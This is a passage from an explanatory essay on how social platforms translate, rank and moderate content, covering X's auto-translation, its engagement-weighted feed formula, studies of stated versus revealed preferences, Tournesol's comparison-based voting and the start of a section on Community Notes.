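Subtitles have no room for alternative translations. Suppose the characters in an English thriller talk for an hour about "the doctor", who turns out to be a woman. An Italian subtitle with "la dottoressa" gives away the ending, and "il dottore" misleads the audience in a way the English did not. Showing both would double the text viewers must read in a few seconds and draw attention to the secret. A good translator might find a neutral phrase for every scene, but that still means choosing one policy for the whole audience.

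Social media platforms now make such choices on a far larger scale. Social Media Today reports that X has extended automatic translation to all users worldwide, using Grok, the AI system that has replaced Google Translate as X's main source of translations. The worldwide launch came on 7 April 2026, after a US launch in late March (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's Threads is also testing automatic translation of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts into English for its American audience.

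Before this change, readers on X had to press a button to get a translation, so they knew they were asking for one. Unseen Japan reports that some Japanese users wonder whether automatic translation causes more friction than harmony. A Japanese writer can leave out the subject and post only "isha desu", literally "is a doctor". English normally needs a subject, so the translation has to supply one and could easily add a gender that the original left open.

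According to a PiunikaWeb (2026) guide, translated posts on X carry a "Show original" link, and readers can turn translation off for one language at a time but not for all languages at once. These controls help people who can read the original, but a reader who knows no Japanese can't tell from "isha desu" that the writer never mentioned gender, and has no reason to suspect it when the English looks normal.

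X could instead ask the writer, who would have to give the gender of every person mentioned, for every language that requires one. Some writers would not want to disclose it. X could also print "he or she" whenever Grok found no clue to the person's gender, or always use "they". Either policy would apply to everyone and be open to the objections people already make to double forms and neutral wordings. None of the studies above tested Grok, so they don't show which pronoun it tends to choose. A Turkish user who posts "o bir doktor" about her sister may never learn whether her English-speaking readers saw "she" or "he".

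## Ranking a social media feed by what people click or by what they say they want

Recommendation looks easier to settle than moderation or translation, because a platform can give every user a different feed. Someone who enjoys political arguments can see those while someone else sees photographs of birds. But the platform has to know what each user wants, and most platforms infer this from what people click, reply to, share and linger over.

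### How X turns predictions into a feed

People on Twitter, now X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of how feeds work. Software has to choose which posts each user sees. Platforms want to keep users entertained. A program can't calculate how entertaining a post is, but it can predict engagement, meaning actions the platform records, such as likes and replies.

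X's main feed is called For You and mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. X uses an AI model called Phoenix to predict how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each post. The ranking software multiplies every probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score(u, x) = Σ w(a) · P(a | u, x)

P(a | u, x) is the predicted probability that user u will take action a on post x, and w(a) is the weight of that action. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to release its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. X's January 2026 release left out the weights. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that outsiders could see that a reply counted in a post's favour and a block against it, but not by how much. X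 published the weights that August, and Social Media Today lists the main ones.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to the post | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share in a private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose X is ranking two posts for a user, Ana. One is a photograph of a cake, which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The other insults the political party she votes for, and she has a 4% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of replying. If a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply has a weight of 5, and all other actions are ignored, the cake scores 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15 and the insult scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.12, so X shows Ana the cake first.

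Replies used to count for more. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that the 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, which would be 13.5 on this scale. With that weight, the cake scores 0.235 and the insult 0.29, so Ana sees the insult first. The insult ranks first once a reply's weight passes 8.

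Ana and the two posts are the same in both calculations, and Phoenix's predictions could be perfectly accurate in both, so a better model would not help to choose between 5 and 13.5. The weights are the specification. Checking a ranking against them is about as easy as checking that numbers are sorted, since anyone with the predictions and the weights can work out the correct order, but people disagree about what the weights should be.

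People also misread the weights. After the August release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's commentary, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of other users' actions. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. If Ana has a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, about as much as a 4.7% chance of a like adds.

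According to JOPR, after computing the sum, X multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75 and the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625. It also raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and reader follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reported this last change in July and remarked that it seemed like something X shouldn't have needed to fix. Each number reflects a view about what a feed is for, such as keeping up with friends or hearing from a variety of people.

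X keeps changing the weights it uses to rank posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick traces these changes in the public code. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Mick also found that X now labels posts that seem designed to attract replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count. The public code omits one switch, so Mick could not confirm that this rule is in effect. If it is, X no longer treats every reply as a sign that a post is worth showing.

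### Why a longer visit need not mean a happier user

A ranking built on engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan object with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

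They turn the example into a model of a user who reads posts one at a time. The user has a reflective self, which they call system 2, and an impulsive self, system 1. System 2 gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Reading a post also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. System 1 reacts faster, and with probability p a post draws the user on to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to stop.

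System 2 therefore wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once it has had enough, the user reads another p/(1 − p) on average before a post fails to hook system 1. The expected length of a visit and its net value to system 2 are

L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = v/(1 − q) − W · L.

If p is 0, only q can make visits longer, and a longer visit means a happier user, but that isn't necessarily true when system 1 affects how long the user stays. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

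| Feed | q | p | Posts system 2 wants | Extra posts | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worth reading | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that measured only visit length would rate the second and third feeds as similarly successful, although one doubles the value to the user and the other removes nearly all of it. In the last row, the user can foresee, using system 2, that the visit will leave them worse off, so they stop opening the app. Engagement rises steadily and then drops to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

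The platform in this model is designed to make its users happy and makes no money from their attention. It goes wrong only because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer, so removing advertising from a real platform wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Engaging content isn't always bad for users, since a post can appeal to their impulses and also be something they want on reflection.

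The model shows that the two kinds of longer visit are hard to tell apart, but not how common the bad kind is, because nobody observes p directly. It also assumes that the preferences of system 2 are the person's real ones, and I am not sure that is always right. Someone who resolves to read only foreign news and then spends a happy hour on celebrity gossip may have been mistaken when she made the resolution. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear.

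### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users said they wanted

A platform can instead ask people what they want, and their answers are called stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far these differ from what Twitter inferred from behaviour in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, covering the screen so that participants couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

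Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The chronological tweets control for people's choice of whom to follow. If Ana's feed is angry only because she follows angry people, her chronological and engagement-ranked tweets should be equally angry. The table shows how far the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied among themselves.

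| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also showed tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to come back. Happiness rose by 0.12, but anger, sadness and anxiety also rose.

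Overall, users liked the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's. But Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. The gap between what users did and what they said they liked was clearest for political tweets.

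GPT-4 rated the same tweets and gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that readers misjudged tweets by their political opponents. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and it captured only the top of each feed at one moment. The chronological feed also reflects deliberate choice imperfectly, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

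Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the new feed showed fewer tweets from the other side overall. It did no better than Twitter's feed at improving how people felt about their political opponents.

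Part of this may be due to the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to pick. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side, but it also added a goal that the researchers had chosen and users had not stated.

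Platforms can rank posts by both clicks and survey answers. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and that including these predictions can help retain users. X's "not interested" button also collects a stated preference. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so engagement still dominates. Someone also has to decide how much weight each signal gets in the formula, as X did when it changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72.

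### Replies from people who object

Epstein and colleagues suggest how engagement could mislead a platform about politics. In September and October 2024 they studied 715 American users of X, chosen to match the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants stated their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and an AI model rated the values expressed in the posts available to each of them.

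People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between a person's values and the posts from those accounts was 0.302, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. X then ranked these posts, and the values it promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with the person's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a repeat study, the mismatch was again clear for Democrats, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

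Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.070. People often reply to a post because they object to it. If a platform counts those replies as interest, it will show people more posts they object to and count their replies to those as further interest.

Epstein and colleagues say this loop still needs a causal test. They also have little evidence on replies, which made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the 961 actions they analysed. They have far more data on the mismatch between people's values and the posts X promoted than on the explanation for it.

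### Changing people's feeds to see what happens

Researchers can also run experiments that change feeds, rather than only comparing them in an audit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* without the platforms' help, using a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments as they loaded. 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube took part over six weeks in the summer of 2022, according to *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (ProMarket, 2025), an article by one of the researchers.

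People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so a platform that judged a toxicity filter by time spent would reject it. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, which suggested that toxic content makes people curious. Curiosity can draw people into quarrels they would rather have missed. In the terms of the potato chip model, hiding toxic posts may have shortened visits by lowering p, which would benefit users, or by lowering q, which would not, and a platform can't tell which from time spent alone.

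Moving posts down seems to have fewer drawbacks for a platform than hiding them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder X feeds in real time for a week. For one group, it lowered posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and for another it raised them. It removed no posts, and users could not notice the change.

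Participants rated their feelings about the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Northeastern University reports that ratings were two points warmer on average for those who saw less of this content and two points cooler for those who saw more. The effect is small, though it came from changing the order of posts for a week. Milli and colleagues add that moving the hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

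The largest of these experiments tested X's algorithm without changing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

Switching the algorithm on affected users' political views. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also used X more.

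Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also found that a chronological feed left political attitudes unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues think a feed can have a lasting effect. New users of the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts after they switch back.

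That is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned only the new feed, not the one people had started with. Users who had gone out of their way to choose a chronological feed may simply respond differently from other users. There were also far fewer of them (1,206, compared with 3,759), so the estimates for them are less precise.

Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party, but Piccardi's reordering did. Both results can be right, because replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed changes many things at once and keeps any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, while the reordering acted only on hostile posts.

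The experiments conducted on X alone and both audits all studied Americans. "The other side" has an obvious meaning in a country with two large parties. In Germany or Brazil, which have many parties, a researcher would first have to decide which ones count as a voter's opponents, and the results might be quite different.

### A different feed for everyone

Personalisation removes the need for one ranking that suits everybody. It resembles the translation window that offers both Italian sentences, and in principle it could go further, because a platform can learn from each choice. X personalises only part of its ranking. Phoenix makes separate predictions for each user, but the published weights are the same for everyone. Ana may think a reply to an insult should count for nothing, but she has no setting she can use to tell X.

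Some newer feeds also let users adjust the ranking weights. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see and change how it ranks posts. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it, and anyone with a Bluesky account can use it.

If everyone had such a tool and used it well, people could stop arguing about what Ana's feed should contain for her sake, but they would still have reason to care what was in it. After an attack in Britain in the summer of 2024, false claims spread on X that the perpetrator was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker. Mobs then attacked mosques and refugee shelters in several towns. Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published ranking code and argues that the company has a responsibility to avoid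 contributing to such harm through its design. We can learn from the code what the ranking favours, but not how many rioters would have stayed at home with a different feed. The people inside the mosques had a stake in what the rioters read, and could not have protected themselves by changing the settings on their own phones.

One user's feed settings also affect what others read, because they influence what that user posts. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, participants who saw less toxic content posted less of it. Writers adapt to rankings too. If most of a journalist's readers use feeds that favour replies, the journalist has a reason to provoke them, and readers with gentler settings will see the same article.

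Governments already regulate some of what feeds recommend. X's code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. JOPR describes it as removing certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law, with different treatment for accounts the user follows. A voter in Brazil can't opt out of that rule by preferring a different feed.

A platform can also build a public aim into the feed, for example by favouring posts that people with opposing views both approve of, or by asking users which posts everyone should see. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" ranking. The last moved down people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. Users saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform, which suggests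 that they need not resent a calmer feed. But someone had to define toxicity and constructive dialogue for everybody in that group, which is the same problem Jigsaw had.

### How many people choose

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that anyone who dislikes it is free to leave it. X offers a chronological feed in a separate tab. In the survey that Gauthier and colleagues ran before their experiment, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed and 76% were using the algorithmic one.

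A quarter is more than I would have guessed, and it shows that people do use a simple, visible alternative. The other three quarters don't necessarily prefer the algorithmic feed, because it was the default and staying with a default takes no decision. Treating their inaction as approval would mean relying on revealed preference again, this time for the choice between feeds. The figure also comes from a 2023 survey panel of Americans who used X at least several times a month, so it may not hold for X's users elsewhere or today.

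Users have to do more when controls are more elaborate. Milli and colleagues cite research in which users struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted even when the platform gave them controls. MySky users have to decide what they want from a feed before they can set it up, and many people have never thought about that.

Switching to X's chronological tab may also fail to undo the algorithm's influence. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about its lasting effects, a user who switches still follows the accounts that the algorithm led her to follow, so their posts appear in her new feed.

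## Tournesol and agreement on a voting procedure

People can adjust their own feeds without agreeing on what a platform should recommend to everybody. Tournesol's users compare YouTube videos by how widely algorithms should recommend them, and the website combines their answers into a public ranking. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who makes science videos on YouTube, told VentureBeat that he had worried about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. He and a few friends built the website in their spare time and founded the nonprofit Tournesol Association in April 2021.

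El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specified governance for tasks whose outputs people can't agree on, and Tournesol is an attempt at it. They compare the problem to criminal punishment. Nobody has managed to specify the correct sentence for every crime, so democracies specified how to make and change sentencing laws instead of leaving the choice to an all-powerful judge. Someone who thinks a five-year sentence is too short can still accept that the court was entitled to impose it.

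The people making this argument have a stake in it. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine all listed the Tournesol Association as an affiliation in the project's 2021 white paper, and Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* describes Hoang as Tournesol's co-founder and president. Hoang also co-wrote the two later papers on scoring and voting discussed below.

Tournesol drew on WeBuildAI, a 2019 system by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues for deciding who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the nonprofit that organises the deliveries all have some voting power. Each participant can let the software learn a model of their preferences or write one by hand, and the models then vote on where a donation goes. In interviews, participants said taking part had improved their ethical judgements and increased their trust in the system. But everyone with a stake in a food delivery belongs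 to one of a few known groups, while YouTube might show a video to anyone in the world.

### Comparing two videos

A Tournesol contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think algorithms should recommend more widely. A score of 0 means the left video is far better, 100 means the right one is, and 50 means they are about equal. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading" and "entertaining and relaxing". The software scores each criterion separately, and users can choose how much each counts in their own recommendations.

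In the *Tournesol* white paper, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain that they did not ask for marks out of ten because they feared that some contributors would overuse the extremes and that people would use the same scale differently. For example, a good mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous people might get a lower mark for reliability than a worse video on another subject.

Comparing takes more effort than rating, which may be an advantage. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, point out that it takes no thought to rate a climate-denial video as harmful. Deciding which of two good explanations of climate change deserves more viewers is harder, and the answer is more informative.

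Tournesol's designers want this extra thought because they are looking for volitions, or what people would want to want after reflection. The party guest eating potato chips had a volition that did not show in his behaviour. Unlike an engagement ranking, Tournesol uses people's judgements about what others should see, so a contributor can enjoy a video and still rank it low.

Hoang and colleagues allow that some comparisons may not express a volition, and they expect many contributors to overlook the side effects of promoting a video widely. Tournesol therefore records how long people take and how they move the slider, in the hope that researchers can learn to recognise the more considered answers. This may be difficult, since people can be slow because they are thinking, confused or interrupted. The idea that comparisons bring people closer to their volitions is plausible but still a hypothesis.

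The extra effort of comparing videos also means that contributors give fewer answers. Fageot and colleagues propose collecting ratings as well, and treat each rating as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. They find that, for the same total effort from contributors, combining ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone when the order of the best items matters most and the system concentrates comparisons on those items.

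### Turning comparisons into scores

Tournesol's software looks for scores that fit the comparisons. Let θ(n, v) be contributor n's score for video v, and let ρ(v) be the public score. The 2021 version chose all these scores together so as to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

Loss = Σ ℓ(θ(n, v) − θ(n, w), r) + λ Σ w(n, v) · |θ(n, v) − ρ(v)| + νλ Σ ρ(v)²

The first sum runs over all comparisons and measures how badly the scores fit them. In each comparison, v is the video on the left, w is the one on the right, and r is the slider's position, rescaled to run from −1 (left far better) to 1 (right far better). Each comparison adds ℓ(t, r) = ln(1 + e^(rt)) to the sum, where t is the left video's score minus the right's.

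Suppose Léa pushes the slider all the way to the left. The comparison then adds 0.69 to the loss if her two videos have equal scores, 0.13 if the left video is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Minimising the loss therefore raises her score for the left video relative to the right one.

Hoang and colleagues noticed that calling two videos equally good had no effect under this formula. When the slider is in the middle, r is 0 and the comparison adds 0.69 whatever the scores are. Later versions fix this with a generalised formula, under which such an answer brings the two scores closer together.

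The second sum ties each contributor's scores to the public ones. It uses the absolute difference between them, not the square, so a contributor pulls on the public score equally hard whether their own score is 5 points away or 500. The weight w(n, v) increases with the number of times the contributor has compared that video, reaching half its maximum at three comparisons and 75% at nine.

The third sum pulls public scores towards zero, so that one or two enthusiasts can't send an obscure video to the top. The constants λ and ν, both set to 1 in 2021, control the strength of the last two effects. These effects hardly matter when there are very many active contributors, and the public score becomes the median of the contributors' scores.

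Limiting each account's influence achieves little if one person can open a thousand accounts. Tournesol gives voting rights to people with an email address from a trusted domain, where creating many fake accounts would be hard, such as the World Health Organization's but not Gmail's. Hoang and colleagues admit that this rule alone excludes most potential contributors, so Tournesol also lets people vouch for one another.

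Solidago, the current version of the software, separates the work into four steps. It assigns voting rights using email domains and vouching, turns each person's comparisons into scores, puts everybody's scores on a common scale, and combines them into public scores.

### One extreme score among five

The choice between a mean and a median matters most when somebody exaggerates. Suppose four contributors give a video scores of 40, 45, 50 and 55. The table shows how a fifth contributor's score changes the result. The last column uses a variant of the median that limits each person's influence to 10 points.

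| Fifth score | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| −100 | 18 | 45 | 30 |
| −1,000 | −162 | 45 | 30 |

The fifth contributor can drag the mean down as far as he likes, but the median falls from 50 to 45 and stays there, because it depends only on which scores are above and below it.

However, the median offers no protection when a single person has scored a video, because that person's score is the median. This happens often on a website where nobody can watch more than a tiny fraction of the videos. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, prove that neither the mean nor the median guarantees a fixed limit on one voter's influence. They propose the regularised median, which is the number z that minimises

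z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ(n)|,

where L is the most that removing one voter can change the result. With L = 10, a lone score of −1,000 gives a result of −10. For the video in the table, the first four contributors alone give 40, so the extreme fifth score lowers the result by exactly 10.

The method also distorts honest votes. When five contributors give scores ranging from 40 to 60, the result is 40 instead of 50, because the formula pulls it towards zero. This pull weakens as more people vote.

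### Contributors who score only a few videos

The table assumes that a 50 means the same thing to everyone. Allouah and colleagues give an example, recast here for videos, in which two groups of voters agree completely but appear to disagree. The true values of four videos are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first group scores only the first three videos and gives them −3, −2 and 0. The second group scores only the last three and gives them 0, 4 and 6. Their scores differ by two points on the second video and four on the third.

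An obvious remedy, rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, would give the third video a score of 1 from the first group only because those people have not scored the fourth video, which is better.

Mehestan, the voting method that Solidago adapts for its common scale, starts with this rescaling and then compares people on the videos they have both scored. In the original scores, the gap between the second and third videos is 2 points for the first group and 4 for the second, so the second group's scale is twice as wide. Halving the second group's scores gives 0, 2 and 3, and adding 2 to the first group's gives −1, 0 and 2. The two groups' scores now match on both videos they share, and the combined scores of −1, 0, 2 and 3 have the same spacing as the true values. With many voters, Mehestan averages such corrections and limits how much any one person can change them.

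Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the voters' shared preferences under certain conditions. Every pair of voters must have scored at least two of the same videos and given them different scores, and enough people must have scored each video. For the four videos above, with L set to 0.1, their formula requires about 1,280 people per video.

That number is sufficient but not always necessary, and Mehestan did well in simulations with only 150 voters. But when voters scored very few items, it did worse than rescaling each person's scores and taking the median, probably because too few voters had scored the same items.

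The proof also assumes that voters already agree and differ only in how they use the scale, which is a more serious limitation for contested tasks. Allouah and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no method with a fixed limit on each voter's influence can always recover preferences that only a majority shares. This would matter for hate speech or news feeds, where people disagree and a vote could at best find a view shared by a majority.

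### When majorities contradict each other

Even honest and complete votes may not produce an overall ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the actions a platform could take on a post.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove | Label | Leave |
| B | Label | Leave | Remove |
| C | Leave | Remove | Label |

Groups A and C prefer removing the post to labelling it. Groups A and B prefer labelling it to leaving it alone, and groups B and C prefer leaving it alone to removing it. Whichever option the platform chooses, two thirds of the voters prefer another one.

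Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. If the platform first holds a vote between "remove" and "label" and then puts the winner against "leave", the post stays up. If it starts with "label" against "leave", the post comes down.

Group C is unusual because its members would rather see a post removed than labelled. They might resent a platform commenting on what people write. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no such cycle can arise if everyone has a favourite point on a line from lenient to strict and prefers options closer to it. Respondents to the survey in ten countries each picked one option instead of ranking them all, so the results don't show how many people think like group C.

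Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem altogether. Arrow's theorem, in its modern form, covers every rule that takes any possible set of rankings of three or more options, from a finite number of people, and always returns a complete group ranking without cycles. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everybody ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
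- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting between pairs satisfies the listed conditions, but the example shows that it can't always return a ranking without cycles.

Tournesol avoids this form of the problem by combining scores. Suppose the three groups express their rankings as scores from 0 to 10.

| Group | Remove | Label | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
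| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The platform leaves the post up. Three numbers always have an order, apart from ties, so there is no cycle. Scores also contain information that rankings lack. Here they show that group B finds leaving the post up nearly as good as labelling it.

But this result is meaningful only if a 6 from group A is comparable with an 8 from group B. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds for scores if they can't be compared between people. Mehestan compares people's scores by using the scores they gave other videos. Those other scores may then affect how two videos rank against each other, which Arrow's condition about pairs forbids. Allouah and colleagues leave it to later work to examine how Mehestan performs on that condition.

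People can also gain by exaggerating their scores. Group A wants the post removed, but would rather see it labelled than left alone. If its members raise their score for "label" from 6 to 10, the median for "label" becomes 10 and "label" wins. Using the median discourages lying when people want an item's final score to be close to their own, but it doesn't prevent exaggeration when they want one item to beat another. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an existing proof of resistance to strategic voting does not quite apply to Tournesol.

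How much this matters depends on the task. A video website can show three closely matched videos in any order without much harm, but a moderator has to choose a single action for each post.

### Disagreement about the procedure

People who disagree about videos may also disagree about the voting procedure. Hoang and colleagues favour giving experts more votes on the reliability of videos about vaccination or climate change. They have also considered extra votes for people from underrepresented communities. "Diversity and inclusion" is one of Tournesol's optional criteria. People could dispute each of these choices on political grounds. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines can easily predict that expert voting will lower the scores of videos he likes.

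Even technical settings can affect how videos are ranked. When Hoang and colleagues varied the constants in the loss function, the ranking changed noticeably, because some videos had far fewer ratings than others.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that democracies have typically solved this problem with constitutions, and that algorithms with partly open-ended goals need something similar. On this view, people don't have to agree permanently on a voting rule, as long as they accept a way of amending it.

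This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection. A procedure is much shorter than a list of verdicts on every video, and it also applies to videos nobody has made yet. People who lose one vote may win the next, which gives them a reason to keep the procedure even when they disagree with a particular verdict.

But a constitution also needs a defined group to adopt it, and that group can't vote on its own membership without first deciding who may vote. States define the group by citizenship, and they enforce their laws even on people who never agreed to the constitution. YouTube has viewers all over the world and no equivalent of citizenship.

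Tournesol hasn't had to face this difficulty, because it has no power over YouTube. It shows its recommendations on its own website and through a browser extension, and anyone who dislikes its voting rules can ignore the recommendations. Voluntary use shows that its users find the rules tolerable, but it is little evidence of whether the rest of YouTube's audience would accept the same rules if YouTube adopted them.

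### Who takes part

Tournesol has few volunteers. Its Firefox extension had 1,707 users in May 2026, 13% fewer than the 1,968 it had in December 2025. These figures leave out people who use other browsers, but include people who have the extension and never compare videos. By comparison, Hoang and colleagues cite an estimate that people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2019, 70% of it as a result of recommendations.

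Many of the individual scores depend on only a few people. In September 2024, *Tournesol (English)*, a user-run community that reposts the recommendations, listed a video that ranked 334th out of 11,537, in the top 3%, based on 18 comparisons by four contributors. Another video in the list had 12 contributors. Both contributor counts are far below the 1,280 people per video in the worked example for Mehestan. In one week, the community had evaluated only 19 new videos in English.

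The contributors do not represent any wider population, because they chose to take part. Hoang and colleagues expected young men with an interest in technology to be overrepresented. In 2021 they found that a few people supplied most of the comparisons, though the limit on individual influence keeps them from dominating the public scores. Hoang's YouTube channel has more than 220,000 subscribers, so many contributors may have come from his audience.

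Tournesol could correct for this imbalance by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, as pollsters do. With so few contributors, however, this would conflict with the aim of limiting each person's influence. If 12 people scored a video, only one of them a woman, and Tournesol gave women half of the voting weight, her vote would count as much as the 11 men's votes combined.

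## Community Notes and the search for agreement between opponents

Tournesol's volunteers have no control over what YouTube shows, but users of X can put a correction directly under somebody else's post through a system called Community Notes. A user who finds a post misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source, and other users rate it. The note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a majority of good ratings isn't enough. Researchers call this principle bridging.

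Twitter began testing the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and X extended it worldwide in 2023. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and a clean record. By March 2025 about 1.15 million people had rated notes.

The pilot began with an ordinary vote, in which 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful" for it to be approved. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) built the system that replaced it at Twitter and describe it in *Birdwatch*. They worried that a vote would let a large group of like-minded people approve a misleading note because it fitted their beliefs.

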